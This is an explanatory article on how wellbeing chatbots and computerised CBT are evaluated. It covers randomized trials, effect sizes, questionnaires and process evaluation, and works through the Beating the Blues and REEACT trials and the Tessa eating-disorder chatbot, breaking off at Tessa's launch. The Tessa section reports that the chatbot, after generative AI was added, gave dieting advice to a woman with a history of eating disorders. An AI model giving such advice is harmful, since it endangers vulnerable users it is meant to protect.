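# Outcome-focused and mechanism-focused evaluation of AI systems meant to improve wellbeing

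## Outcomes, mechanisms and the ways to evaluate a wellbeing chatbot

A wellbeing chatbot is a computer program that converses with people and is meant to make them feel better, usually less depressed, anxious or lonely. Some pick their replies from scripts that clinicians wrote. Others generate each reply with a large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT. Companion apps use this technology to play the part of a friend or partner. People who evaluate either kind of chatbot start by asking whether it helped the person who used it.

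Evaluators can judge a wellbeing chatbot by its outcomes, meaning what happens to its users, or study its mechanisms, meaning how it comes to affect them. Suppose a man who lives alone and has felt low for months begins talking to a chatbot most evenings, and eight weeks later he feels better. A trialist would study outcomes by comparing symptom scores between two groups of people like him, one with the chatbot and one without. Other evaluators would mostly look for mechanisms. A process evaluator would first check the usage logs to see how much he used the chatbot. A realist evaluator would ask whether living alone mattered, and check whether users who have company improved too. An interviewer would ask him what changed.

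### Random assignment and what an average hides

The man's recovery is weak evidence by itself. About a third of untreated cases of depression remit within six months, as Harrer, Cuijpers and colleagues (2023) point out in *Evaluation of randomized controlled trials*, a primer for mental health researchers. To know what the chatbot did for him, one would have to compare two versions of the same eight weeks:

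*τᵢ = Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)*

Here *Yᵢ(1)* is person *i*'s symptom score with the chatbot, *Yᵢ(0)* is the score that person would have had without it, and *τᵢ* is the chatbot's effect on that person. Only one of the two scores can be observed, which statisticians call the fundamental problem of causal inference.

Random assignment avoids this problem by comparing groups instead of estimating each person's effect. If people chose whether to use the chatbot, those with worse symptoms or higher hopes might choose it more often, and any later difference between users and non-users would partly reflect that. An outcome trial assigns people at random, so nothing about a person affects which group they join, and each group's average estimates what the other's would have been under the other condition. The difference between the two averages therefore estimates the average treatment effect, the mean of the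 unobservable individual effects *τᵢ*. The groups don't have to be identical for this to work. Chance leaves some imbalance in any finite sample, and analysts can adjust for the starting scores.

Suppose 200 people have an average score of 15 on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire that runs from 0 to 27, with higher scores meaning worse symptoms. Researchers randomly assign 100 of them to use a chatbot and 100 to wait. Eight weeks later, the chatbot group averages 9 and the waiting group 12. The chatbot's estimated effect is three points, because the waiting group improved by three points without it, though the developer might advertise the chatbot group's full six-point improvement. Dividing the estimated effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average, gives an effect size. If the standard deviation is 6, the effect size is 3 ÷ 6 =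 0.5. Researchers call this figure Cohen's *d*, or Hedges' *g* when they add a correction for small samples.

The spread in the example is realistic. Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams (2001), in *The PHQ-9*, found a standard deviation of 6.1 among patients with major depression. They also give the usual convention that an effect size of 0.5 is moderate and 0.8 is large. This convention helps in comparing trials that used different questionnaires, but not in judging whether three points would make a difference to anyone's life. *Evaluation of the Teaching Recovery Techniques community-based intervention for unaccompanied refugee youth*, a report on a Swedish trial, cites a suggested threshold of five points for a clinically relevant change. That threshold applies to one person's change, though, and many people can change by more than five points even when the average difference between groups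 is only three.

Now suppose that 40 of the 100 people given the chatbot stopped using it in the first week. Their final scores average 10.5, while those of the 60 who continued average 8. Comparing only those 60 with the waiting group, which averages 12, would raise the effect size to 0.67, but they chose to continue and may already have been recovering. Intention-to-treat analysis keeps everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, whether or not they used the chatbot, so it compares 9 with 12. *Errors in the implementation, analysis, and reporting of randomization* explains that a trial tests what participants "are assigned to, not what they actually did". This comparison is the useful one for a health service deciding whether to offer a chatbot, because some of its patients will give up too. The analysis still needs final scores from the people who left. If everyone whom the chatbot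 upset also stopped answering questionnaires, the trial would overstate the benefit, and statistical methods for filling in missing scores depend on assumptions that nobody can test.

The main result of even a flawless trial is an average. An average gain of three points could mean that every user gained three points, or that half gained eight, 30% were unaffected and 20% got five points worse (0.5 × 8 − 0.2 × 5 = 3). The difference matters to someone deciding whether to recommend the chatbot to a particular patient, but it can't be seen from the average alone. *Psychedelic-assisted therapy as a complex intervention* cites Deaton and Cartwright, two critics of over-reliance on trials, who similarly object that an average may have little practical value when effects vary widely between people. Trialists can compare subgroups, but only ones they thought to define, and estimates for small subgroups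 are unreliable.

### Compared with what?

The size of an effect also depends on what the comparison group received. In a waitlist trial, that group receives nothing during the study and gets the intervention afterwards. This design is cheap and seems fair to participants. According to *Methods for pragmatic randomized clinical trials of pain therapies*, a waitlist accounts for the natural course of an illness and for regression to the mean (the tendency of people who join a study at a low point to drift back towards their usual state), but not for placebo effects. Waiting may even prolong symptoms if people put off changes until their turn comes.

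In *The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression*, Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues (2024) pooled 333 randomized trials with 41,480 participants. Therapy had an average effect size of 0.95 against a waitlist and 0.63 against usual care, and the gap remained after adjusting for other differences between the trials. Most of the gap seems to come from the comparison groups, since people in usual care improved by 0.64 standard deviations during a trial and people on waitlists improved by only 0.37. The review excluded treatments with no human support, so its figures do not apply directly to a chatbot that works alone, but waitlist comparisons are suspect there for the same reasons.

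An active control gives the comparison group another plausible activity, such as a self-help workbook or a general-purpose chatbot. Both groups then spend time on something and have some reason to expect improvement, so any remaining difference is better evidence of what this particular chatbot adds. The measured effect will usually be smaller. However, researchers choose the active control, and they can choose a weak one. Harrer and colleagues describe psychotherapy trials in which investigators committed to a new treatment set up the rival as an "intent-to-fail" condition. A chatbot company can likewise make its product look better by comparing it with a dull leaflet. Any finding holds only relative to the comparison used, so a chatbot that beats a waitlist has not been shown to match a therapist or a walk with a friend.

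### What the questionnaires measure

Most outcome trials of wellbeing chatbots rely on short self-report questionnaires. The PHQ-9 covers the nine symptoms that psychiatrists use to diagnose depression, including loss of interest and thoughts of being better off dead. *A Brief Measure for Assessing Generalized Anxiety Disorder* (Spitzer, Kroenke and colleagues, 2006) introduced the GAD-7, which covers symptoms of anxiety. On both, people rate how often each problem bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"). The WHO-5, which the World Health Organization (2024) now publishes, has only positive statements, so it can detect improvement in people who already feel all right as well as in people who feel bad.

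The UCLA Loneliness Scale is the standard instrument for measuring loneliness. The current long version, from Russell's *UCLA Loneliness Scale (Version 3)* (1996), has 20 items, and a later short form has three. For *Measuring loneliness* (2024), Gosling, Colle and colleagues gave both versions to 1,742 French midwifery students.

| Scale | What people rate | Score | Usual cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
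| PHQ-9 | Nine symptoms of depression | 0 to 27, higher is worse | 5 mild, 10 moderate, 15 moderately severe, 20 severe |
| GAD-7 | Seven symptoms of anxiety, such as uncontrollable worry and trouble relaxing | 0 to 21, higher is worse | 5 mild, 10 moderate, 15 severe |
| WHO-5 | Five statements about the past two weeks, such as having felt cheerful or woken up rested | 0 to 25, multiplied by four to give 0 to 100, higher is better | Below 50 suggests poor wellbeing |
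| UCLA, 20 items | How often statements about loneliness and connection apply | 20 to 80, higher is lonelier | Above 43 is the most common |
| UCLA, 3 items | How often they feel left out, feel isolated and lack companionship | 3 to 9, higher is lonelier | None agreed |

Cut-off scores need careful interpretation. A PHQ-9 score of 10 or more identified 88% of the patients whom an interviewer diagnosed with major depression, but 12% of those without it also scored that high, so the score works well for screening but poorly for diagnosis. Cut-offs for loneliness are more of a problem because researchers disagree on where to set them. *Increased prevalence of loneliness and associated risk factors during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a Canadian study of ageing, classed people as lonely if they scored at least 5 on the short form of the loneliness scale, while other researchers use 6 or 7. Gosling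 and colleagues found that the share of students classed as lonely varied strikingly with the cut-off, although the short and long forms performed similarly when scores were treated as continuous. A claim that a chatbot "reduced the number of lonely users by a third" therefore deserves more suspicion than a difference in average scores.

Participants know whether they got the chatbot and rate their own wellbeing, so someone who liked it may report feeling a little better out of goodwill. A team that collects several scales can also report only the one that changed, unless someone holds it to a plan. Registering the main outcome in advance prevents this, but Harrer and colleagues cite reviews in which only 15 to 40% of recent psychotherapy trials had done so.

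### Mechanisms and mediators

Even if the invented trial were real and the half-standard-deviation effect held up, nobody would yet know why the chatbot helped. The man in the example may have learned to question his harsher thoughts, felt that something was listening, or benefited from the routine of writing about his day at nine every evening. Each of these is a candidate mechanism, a process by which an intervention produces its effect in a person, and they lead to different predictions. If the routine produced the benefit, a paper diary might work as well. If he improved because he felt heard, the benefit may last only while he has the chatbot.

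Researchers disagree about what counts as a mechanism. In *Can "realist" randomised controlled trials be genuinely realist?*, Van Belle, Wong and colleagues (2016) define it as people's response to the resources an intervention offers, such as information or support. People reason about what is offered and then act on it, or don't. By this definition, an app feature such as a nightly check-in message is a resource, and the mechanism is the response it triggers in the user, which could be relief for one person and irritation for another. Evaluators often confuse the two. Renmans and Castellano Pleguezuelo (2022) reviewed 166 published realist studies in *Methods in realist evaluation* and repeat an earlier finding that many of the "mechanisms" in such work were components of the programme.

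A mediator is narrower than a mechanism. It is a measured variable that researchers think carries part of the intervention's effect to the outcome. For example, a trial team might measure therapeutic alliance (the user's sense of bond and shared purpose with a therapist or program) in week two, then use mediation analysis to estimate how much of the improvement at week eight came through it. This estimate is at best a clue to the mechanism, because the trial randomized people to the chatbot but not to a strong or weak alliance, and users who are already recovering may report a warmer bond. Van Belle and colleagues object more fundamentally that a process unfolding between a person and their circumstances cannot be reduced to a set of scores.

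### Studying how a chatbot works

Process evaluators ask what happened between the offer of an intervention and its result. The standard British guidance, *Process evaluation of complex interventions* (Moore, Audrey and colleagues, 2015), covers how an intervention was delivered, how people responded to it and how its setting affected it. The value of process evaluation is clearest when a trial finds no effect. If 80 of 100 people never got past the first conversation, the trial mostly tested how the chatbot was introduced, and a better introduction may help. If they used it regularly for eight weeks and felt no different, the chatbot's design may be the problem. Moore and colleagues advise evaluators to analyse process data before they know the trial's result, where possible, because it is easy to explain any result once it is known.

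Realist evaluators ask what works, for whom, in what circumstances and why. Pawson and Tilley developed the approach in the 1990s, and BetterEvaluation's *Realist evaluation* outlines it. Its basic unit is the context-mechanism-outcome configuration. For a chatbot, one configuration might be that people who are ashamed of their low mood (context) find it easier to admit the problem to a listener that cannot gossip (mechanism), and go on to seek treatment (outcome). Evaluators start with a guess of this kind, collect whatever data bear on it, and revise it. They compare groups of people within the same programme, so they do not need to construct a control group. Realists themselves say that their conclusions are modest, offering plausible explanations and the conditions under which these hold, but no universal verdict.

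Interviews show how users experienced the chatbot, including things the questionnaires left out. A participant may mention, for example, that he stopped phoning his sister. Realist evaluations rely heavily on interviews. Renmans and Castellano Pleguezuelo found that 161 of their 166 studies used them, and 53 of those used nothing else. Who gets interviewed also matters, because about a third of the studies with interviews included only people involved in running the programme and none of the people it was for. Co-design goes further by involving future users in decisions about what the system should do, which shows what would be acceptable and useful to build. Neither method supplies the missing *Yᵢ(0)*. A man who is sure that he recovered because of the chatbot is describing his recovery sincerely, but neither he nor anyone else can observe how the same eight weeks would have gone without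 it.

### Heavy use and dependence

Emotional dependence means needing a system for emotional support to the point of being distressed without it or losing other support. It is harder to evaluate than depression, and the obvious indicator, engagement (how often and how long people use a system), is easy for companies to log but misleading. The logs of three people who each use a chatbot for 90 minutes a day may look identical, even if one is practising exercises that help, another is going through a terrible month and would otherwise be awake with nobody to talk to, and the third has stopped answering messages from friends because the chatbot is easier company.

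A correlation between hours of use and loneliness is observational evidence, even within the chatbot group of a randomized trial. The trial randomly assigns who gets the chatbot, but users decide how much to use it, and lonely people may use it more because they are lonely. To test whether the amount of use affects loneliness, researchers would have to randomize something that changes it, such as a daily limit or a feature that makes the chatbot act more like a friend. They would also need to ask users directly about dependence, for instance how they feel when the service is down and who else they talk to.

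None of the four scales in the table covers this, and the loneliness scale could even be misleading. A person whose only companion is a chatbot may truthfully report that they rarely lack companionship, which would improve their score.

Trials may also be too short to detect problems with dependence, most of which would develop over months, while a typical trial might last four or eight weeks. Following users for longer doesn't fix this in a waitlist trial, because the waiting group gets the chatbot when the study ends, which leaves no group without it. If users in both groups are seeing less of their friends a year later, the trial can't show whether the chatbot contributed.

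### Combining the two approaches

Researchers can do both kinds of evaluation at once, and the British guidance encourages them to put process evaluations inside trials. They disagree about whether the two kinds can be fully merged. In 2015 a team described its trial of an anti-bullying programme in secondary schools as a "realist" randomized trial, which would test context-mechanism-outcome configurations statistically. Van Belle and colleagues replied that this was a contradiction. They argued that a trial can handle only a few simple configurations at a time, and that people's responses to an intervention are rarely few or simple. Bonell, Warren and colleagues (2016), in *Realist trials and the testing of context-mechanism-outcome configurations*, defended realist trials. Porter, McConnell and Reid (2017), in *The possibility of critical realist randomised controlled trials*, agreed with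 Van Belle and colleagues that trials and realist evaluation are incompatible, but looked to a different branch of realist philosophy for a way to improve trials.

The school trial has since reported, and Warren, Melendez-Torres and Bonell (2022) discuss it in *Are realist randomised controlled trials possible?* The programme reduced bullying after three years, but a first mediation analysis across all the schools found no sign of the predicted mechanisms, such as a stronger commitment to school. The researchers then returned to their interviews, which suggested that the programme had worked differently in different schools. They tested a narrower hypothesis and found that pupils' sense of belonging explained part of the reduction, but only in schools that already had strong leadership, little bullying and an inclusive culture. Bullying also fell in other schools, through some other mechanism.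 Neither the average across schools nor the interviews alone would have shown this, which makes the study the best argument in this literature for combining methods, whether or not the result counts as realist.

The remaining dispute is over how much evidence each claim needs. Trialists are right that thirty grateful users cannot establish that a chatbot relieves depression, because some of them would have recovered anyway. But the average result from one trial is weak evidence for offering the same chatbot indefinitely to people lonelier than those in the trial. Claiming that the chatbot does not foster dependence also requires evidence that a short trial with a symptom scale is not designed to collect.

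## Computerised therapy in British general practice

Computerised cognitive behaviour therapy is a forerunner of the wellbeing chatbot. Cognitive behaviour therapy (CBT) teaches people to question the thoughts that keep them low and to change the habits that go with them. Demand for it far exceeded the supply of therapists, so by the early 2000s developers were offering it as a fixed course that patients could work through on a computer. The programs could not hold a conversation, but evaluators still had to establish, as they do with chatbots, whether patients got better because of the software. An early British trial suggested that the software helped patients, but a much larger one suggested that it did not. Interviews with patients from the larger trial help explain the difference.

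### An early success

Beating the Blues, a program from the company Ultrasis, consists of a 15-minute video and eight weekly sessions of about 50 minutes, with homework in between. In *Clinical efficacy of computerised cognitive-behavioural therapy for anxiety and depression*, Proudfoot, Ryden and colleagues (2004) tested it on 274 patients with depression, anxiety or both at 11 general practices in London and south-east England. They randomly assigned 146 patients to the program and 128 to usual treatment, which was whatever the GP (family doctor) prescribed, such as antidepressants or referral to a counsellor. They had already published results for the first 167 patients in 2003.

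Patients used the program at the surgery. A practice nurse checked that they had logged on, left the room, and returned at the end to check their printouts and book the next session. Nurses were told to spend no more than five minutes with a patient at the start of each session and five at the end, a maximum of 80 minutes over the whole course.

The team measured depression with the Beck Depression Inventory, a 21-item questionnaire scored from 0 to 63. Both groups started at about 25. Two months later, the program group averaged 12.1 and the usual-treatment group 18.4. Six months after that, they averaged 9.3 and 14.9. After adjusting for starting scores and several other factors, the team estimated that the program lowered scores by 4.6 points across the follow-ups, compared with usual treatment. The 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data) ran from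 2.4 to 6.8.

The trial may have overstated the program's benefit because many depression scores were missing. Only 112 of the 146 people in the program group supplied any depression score after the trial began, against 109 of the 128 in usual treatment. Some of the researchers also had a financial interest in the program. A companion paper, *Cost-effectiveness of computerised cognitive-behavioural therapy for anxiety and depression in primary care* (2004), declares that Judith Proudfoot and Jeffrey Gray were minority partners in selling it and that two other trial researchers sometimes consulted for Ultrasis. The company also paid for the trial's second phase.

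In 2002, the National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on which treatments to offer, declined to recommend computerised CBT. NICE's *Computerised cognitive behaviour therapy for depression and anxiety* (2006) reversed that decision for Beating the Blues, recommending it as an option for mild and moderate depression. The only published randomized evidence was this one trial, for which NICE gave an effect size of 0.65. The results of a second trial stayed confidential. The economists who estimated cost-effectiveness took patients' chances of recovery from the same published trial, so if the trial overstated the benefit, it also made the program look more cost-effective.

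Digital Health's *Guidance on computerised CBT launched* (2007) reported that local health trusts had until the end of March 2007 to make a recommended program available. Staff at two demonstration sites, in Doncaster and Newham, had found that patients were more at ease when somebody helped them through the sessions.

### The REEACT trial

In 2008 the NHS's research funder commissioned an independent test called REEACT. *Computerised cognitive behaviour therapy (cCBT) as treatment for depression in primary care* (Gilbody, Littlewood and colleagues, 2015) reports on the trial, which recruited 691 adults from 83 English practices. All scored at least 10 on the PHQ-9, and the average was 16.7, which counts as moderately severe depression. A computer assigned 210 of them to Beating the Blues, 242 to MoodGYM and 239 to usual GP care alone. MoodGYM is a free web course from the Australian National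 University, with five weekly modules and a sixth week of revision.

People in the two program groups also kept their usual GP care. Researchers encouraged them to use the programs at home. Technicians phoned every week to motivate them and sort out computer problems, but did not offer therapy. The main outcome was the share of people who still scored 10 or more after four months.

| Still scoring 10 or more on the PHQ-9 | 4 months | 12 months | 24 months |
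|---|---|---|---|
| Beating the Blues | 50% | 35% | 42% |
| MoodGYM | 49% | 30% | 34% |
| Usual GP care alone | 44% | 40% | 39% |

Neither program did better than usual care at four months. Gilbody and colleagues reported an odds ratio, which is 1 when the odds of still being depressed are the same in both groups and below 1 when the program helps. It was 1.19 for Beating the Blues (confidence interval 0.75 to 1.88) and 0.98 for MoodGYM (0.62 to 1.56). Both intervals exclude 0.5, the effect the trial was designed to detect, but not a smaller benefit. About a quarter of the participants had dropped out by then, but the conclusion was the same whether the analysts counted all the dropouts as recovered or all as still depressed.

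At 12 months the MoodGYM group was doing better than the usual-care group, with an odds ratio of 0.56 (0.34 to 0.93). This was one of many secondary comparisons, and by 24 months there was no longer evidence of a difference. A delayed effect also seems unlikely, because the course made no difference at four months and most people had already given up on it by then.

Most people had stopped using the programmes before finishing them. About 80% logged in at least once, but the median patient completed two of the eight sessions of Beating the Blues or one of the six sessions of MoodGYM. Beating the Blues was finished by 31 of 210 people (15%), and MoodGYM by 29 of 242 (12%). The technicians tried to contact each person a median of 13 times. People answered about three calls each and received roughly six minutes of support in total.

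Gilbody and colleagues concluded that the NHS should reconsider promoting and buying such programs, which follows from the result whatever its cause. They also attributed the result to low use rather than a lack of efficacy, a claim about mechanism that the trial's averages cannot confirm or rule out. If finishing Beating the Blues reduced depression by 0.65 standard deviations, starting without finishing did nothing, and 15% of people finished, the average effect on the whole group would be 0.15 × 0.65, or about 0.1. REEACT's estimate at four months was −0.08, very slightly worse than usual care, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.12. An effect of 0.1 is just inside that interval and zero is well inside it, so the program could work well for the few who finish, or it could help nobody.

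### What patients told interviewers

For *Patient experience of computerised therapy for depression in primary care* (2015), Knowles, Lovell and colleagues interviewed 36 people from the two program groups in their homes. They analysed the interviews before anyone knew the trial's result. They classed nine as positive about computerised therapy, ten as negative and 17 as ambivalent.

The same features pleased some patients and put others off. One woman valued being able to log on at three in the morning. A man said it would be rude not to turn up for a therapist, but he could easily not bother with a computer. Another woman could write down her feelings because she was not speaking to a person, and felt "that the computer cared", though she knew that sounded ridiculous. Others said that working alone at a screen made them lonelier. The content also annoyed some patients, including a 56-year-old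 who complained that MoodGYM's characters were all "young people who were just having boyfriend or shopping problems".

Depression itself made the therapy harder for some patients to use. A 59-year-old man switched MoodGYM off for the first two or three months because its questions only served to "show me how miserable I was". Another patient thought that a deeply depressed person would probably fail to keep up and feel worse as a result. REEACT's safety monitoring was unlikely to catch this kind of harm, because an evening of feeling like a failure would not have counted as a serious adverse event. Clinical reviewers examined 49 such events, mostly hospital admissions, and judged 48 unrelated or unlikely to be related to the treatment. They had too little information to judge the other.

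All the interviewees wanted more support or monitoring. The researchers called the therapy "supported", but the patients did not see it that way, and they did not expect a GP to provide the missing support in a ten-minute appointment. They also could not tell in advance whether the therapy would suit them, since an initial preference for it did not consistently predict who liked it.

The interviews by Knowles and colleagues probably under-represent the typical REEACT patient, who did a session or two and never came back. Only about 10% of the people invited took part, and their average age was 51, compared with 40 in the whole trial. They reported using their program about six times on average, though they may have overstated their use or logged on without completing a session.

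### Applying the process evaluation framework

Evaluators can combine the usage figures with the interviews by using the process evaluation guidance that Moore and colleagues wrote for the UK Medical Research Council, which covers implementation, mechanisms of impact and context. They first write down how the intervention should work. For these programs, a depressed patient should log on every week, learn to recognise unhelpful thoughts, practise on real problems through the homework, begin to think and act differently, and become less depressed. The weekly phone call is meant to encourage the patient to continue. Evaluators can then look for the step that failed.

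Implementation covers what patients received. *Protocol for the process evaluation for a cluster randomised controlled trial*, a plan for evaluating a school programme on childhood anxiety, divides it into fidelity (whether people delivered the intervention as intended), dose (how much of it they delivered), reach, and adaptations. Fidelity in REEACT seems to have been good, since the software was standard and a clinician checked recordings of the phone calls. Reach was also decent, as about 80% of patients logged in.

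The problem was that patients completed too few sessions. *Predictors of Use and Drop Out From a Web-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, a study of a later trial of Beating the Blues, lists the topics of the programme's eight sessions. Patients define their problems in the first and learn about automatic thoughts in the second, but do not start challenging unhelpful thoughts until the fourth. If the version in REEACT followed the same order, the median patient stopped before reaching this core part of the therapy.

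To study mechanisms, evaluators look at how people responded, at mediators, and at unplanned effects. The interviews describe people's responses in detail, and they include an example of an unplanned effect: answering MoodGYM's questions made one man feel worse. Dependence would be another, but neither trial measured it, and it would have had little chance to develop in a session or two.

The early trial has better evidence on mediators than REEACT. Proudfoot and colleagues measured attributional style, the way people explain good and bad events. People who blame their failures on lasting faults in themselves are more prone to depression. The program group's score for bad events ended up about 11 points better than the usual-treatment group's. Relative to the spread of scores, this gap was larger than the one for depression. These results are consistent with the program working by changing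 how patients think. But the team measured attributions and depression at the same visits, so the data do not show which changed first. REEACT had no comparable measure, so it could not show whether the few who finished the program came to think differently.

Context is everything around the program that affects how it works. Patients in the early trial had an appointment at the surgery and a nurse who would notice if they missed it, whereas most REEACT patients logged in from home. Their GPs rarely followed up. Knowles and colleagues suggest this may be because the GPs assumed the study team was monitoring the patients.

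These findings suggest that patients stopped the therapy before they had learned much, because they were depressed and nobody was expecting them. Researchers would have to assign support to patients at random to test that explanation.

### Adding a person on the phone

REEACT's researchers did this in a second trial, REEACT-2 (Gilbody, Brabyn and colleagues, 2018, *Telephone-supported computerised cognitive–behavioural therapy*). They gave MoodGYM to 369 patients and assigned 187 of them to eight phone calls from a support worker as well. In the first call, which took 30 to 40 minutes, the support worker introduced CBT and helped the patient set goals. The next six took 10 to 20 minutes each and dealt with motivation and obstacles, and the last reviewed what the patient had learned. The support workers had a manual and one day of training. The other 182 patients had a helpline number but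 no regular calls.

At four months, the people offered calls averaged 8.5 on the PHQ-9 and the others averaged 10.4. The difference of 1.9 points (confidence interval 0.5 to 3.3) corresponds to an effect size of 0.32. By 12 months it had shrunk to 0.9 points, and the confidence interval included zero. Calls also increased use. Of the people offered them, 46% completed at least two sessions, compared with 29% of the others, but only 19% finished all five modules, compared with 10%.

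Defenders of computerised therapy can fairly cite this result in reply to REEACT. They can also cite the reviews that Gilbody and colleagues summarise, in which therapist-guided programs had larger effects than unguided ones. Trials of guided and unguided programs may differ in other ways, but a review of small trials that compared the two directly also suggested that guided programs have larger effects.

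REEACT-2 does not show, however, that MoodGYM works when people use it. A patient who took every call spent at least an hour and a half talking to someone who explained CBT and asked how things were going, and the calls might have helped without any software. A third group with the calls but no MoodGYM would have tested this. The trial also had no group with usual GP care alone, so it does not show whether MoodGYM with calls is better than usual care.

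### Why the early result did not repeat

| | Proudfoot and colleagues | REEACT | REEACT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Beating the Blues | Beating the Blues or MoodGYM | MoodGYM with structured calls |
| Comparison | Usual GP treatment | Usual GP care | MoodGYM without regular calls |
| Human support | Up to 80 minutes with a nurse at the surgery | About 6 minutes by phone | Eight scheduled calls, most of them 10 to 20 minutes |
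| Use | 35% withdrew in the first phase, 22% in the second | 15% and 12% finished | 19% finished with calls, 10% without |
| Effect on depression | 4.6 points on the Beck inventory | None found at four months | 1.9 points on the PHQ-9 at four months |

Usual care may have improved between the early trial and REEACT. In REEACT, 84% of the usual-care group took medication for depression in the first year, compared with 42% in the early trial, though the two figures cover different periods. The NHS had also set up a national talking-therapy service by then. GP records show that 13% of REEACT's usual-care group used it, compared with 5% and 7% of the program groups, so a few people without a program may have seen a therapist instead. The comparison group also matters in app trials. *Cognitive reappraisal in mHealth interventions to foster mental health in adults* pooled trials of apps that teach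 people to rethink upsetting situations, and found a benefit over passive comparison groups but none over active ones. The results of later trials of AI chatbots such as Therabot may also depend on the comparison group.

In REEACT's usual-care group, 19% also reported using computerised CBT on their own. This would have partly diluted any effect. If 83% of one group and 19% of the other use a program to the same extent, the measured difference should still be about three-quarters of what it would be with no users in the comparison group.

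Differences in support seem a stronger explanation. REEACT's team intended its phone calls to match or exceed the help in earlier trials, but six minutes on the phone is much less support than a weekly appointment with a nurse in the building. REEACT-2 makes this explanation more credible, as does a meta-analysis of 79 app trials that HCPLive's *Mental Health Apps Gain High Uptake but Struggle With Adherence, Retention* (2025) describes, in which reminders and human support improved engagement.

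Low use partly results from limited support, so it should not count as a wholly separate explanation. It may also result from a weakness of the program, since the interviewees with negative views told Knowles and colleagues that they had stopped on purpose because they were dissatisfied. More use does not guarantee more benefit, as a later trial of the therapy app Limbic Care showed.

The published evidence makes this hard to determine. *Systematic Review and Meta-Analyses of Mental Health App RCTs* covered 92 trials. Only 76% of them reported any engagement data, and those used 25 different measures. *Association between user engagement and clinical outcomes in smartphone apps* found 28 studies of whether heavier users improved more. Seven reported no significant link and left out the figures a reviewer would need to include them properly. Published figures may therefore overstate the importance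 of use.

The severity of patients' depression is a weaker explanation. NICE had recommended Beating the Blues only for mild and moderate cases, and patients in REEACT blamed the severity of their depression for their difficulties. But in the early trial, the program's effect on depression did not depend on how depressed people were at the start.

Developers can affect a trial by choosing comparisons and analyses that flatter their product, or by running it better than a busy health service would. *Effects of emotionally oriented parental interventions*, a review of parenting programmes, cites psychotherapy research in which reported effects were larger when the developer belonged to the research team, and larger still when the developer was an author and also trained or supervised the therapists. It also notes that a developer's presence helps to ensure correct delivery. Evidence on digital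 programs is less settled. *Clinical Trials for Digital Health Interventions*, a 2026 review of earlier reviews, started from the premise that nobody had established how much developers' involvement varies or whether it biases results. The early trial had the developers, the nurse and the surgery appointment, and REEACT had none of them, so no analysis of these two trials can separate the developers' influence from that of the other changes.

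Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between the two trials' results. The early trial's confidence interval starts at 2.4 points, about a quarter of a standard deviation, while REEACT's four-month interval for the same program ends at 0.12. Chance combined with selective publication is more plausible. If many teams run small trials and mostly the encouraging ones are published, the first published result for a program will tend to overstate its benefit, and a larger trial will tend to find a smaller one, even if everyone behaved honestly.

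Reviewers look for this by checking whether small trials report suspiciously large effects. *App-Based Interventions for Moderate to Severe Depression* pooled 13 studies and found an effect size of 0.50, which fell to 0.43 after correcting for trials that seemed to be missing. The drop is modest, but 13 studies are few for detecting such a pattern, and the reviewers had concerns about bias in all of them.

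*Public availability of evidence-based mental health apps* rated only 10% of the trials of self-guided apps it reviewed as having a low risk of bias. Users often knew which group they were in when they rated their own symptoms, and many researchers had not registered their analyses in advance. Apps that the public can download had an average effect size of 0.33. But the prediction interval, which estimates where the true effect in a new trial would fall, ran from −0.60 to 1.27, so a health service that relied on the average could choose an app that helps a great deal or one that makes people worse.

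Later reviews can also omit published null results. *Classifying the features of digital mental health interventions*, a 2025 review meant to help patients choose between programs, summarises the trial evidence for eight of them. Its entry for Beating the Blues includes the favourable early findings but does not mention REEACT.

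## Tessa: a tested eating-disorder chatbot that later gave harmful advice

A company can change its chatbot after a trial. Tessa, a chatbot for preventing eating disorders, did fairly well in a randomized trial. The company that ran it later added generative AI, and in 2023 Tessa gave dieting advice to a woman with a history of eating disorders.

### The trial

Tessa delivered an automated version of Student Bodies, an online CBT course for women worried about their weight and shape. The original course needed trained moderators, whose guidance improved its results but made it expensive to offer widely. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, C. Barr Taylor and their colleagues therefore wrote a chatbot to do part of the moderators' job. It led users through an introduction and eight conversations on topics such as media images, critical comments and bingeing. The team wrote the replies in advance, and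 X2AI, later renamed Cass, supplied the software.

Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues published the trial's results in *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021). They randomly assigned 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder to Tessa or a waitlist and followed them for six months. The Tessa group had 352 women and the waitlist had 348, according to The Hospitalist (2022), a medical news outlet. The participants' average age was 21, and 85% were White.

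| Tessa compared with the waitlist | 3 months | 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Concern about weight and shape | d = −0.20 | d = −0.19 |
| Belief in thinness as an ideal | No difference | No difference |
| Overall eating-disorder symptoms | d = −0.29 | No significant difference |
| Depression and anxiety | No difference | No difference |
| Odds of staying free of an eating disorder | 2.37 times as high (1.37 to 4.11) | 2.13 times as high (1.26 to 3.59) |

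Negative effect sizes favour Tessa. The effects on weight concern were small, and they (p = 0.03 and 0.04) would not be statistically significant after a strict correction for testing two main outcomes. The result in the last row is more impressive, but an odds ratio of 2.13 does not mean that twice as many women stayed well. If 80% of the waitlist group had stayed well, it would correspond to 89% of the Tessa group.

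One likely way for the course to prevent eating disorders was by weakening the belief that thin is best. That belief did not change in the trial, so if Tessa prevented some cases, it probably did so in another way. The trial was also limited by its comparison with a waitlist. Evelyn Attia, a psychiatrist who advised the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) on research, told The Hospitalist that this made it hard to know how Tessa would do against other interventions.

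### Launch and withdrawal

NEDA agreed to offer Tessa on its website soon after the trial. Fitzsimmons-Craft called this "the fastest research-to-practice translation I've ever seen". The plan was to offer it to people at high risk and to people who screened positive for an eating disorder. The second group was new. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) explains that the developers excluded anyone who screened positive when they recruited women for the course. Healthy-eating advice that suits a worried student could harm someone who is already starving herself.

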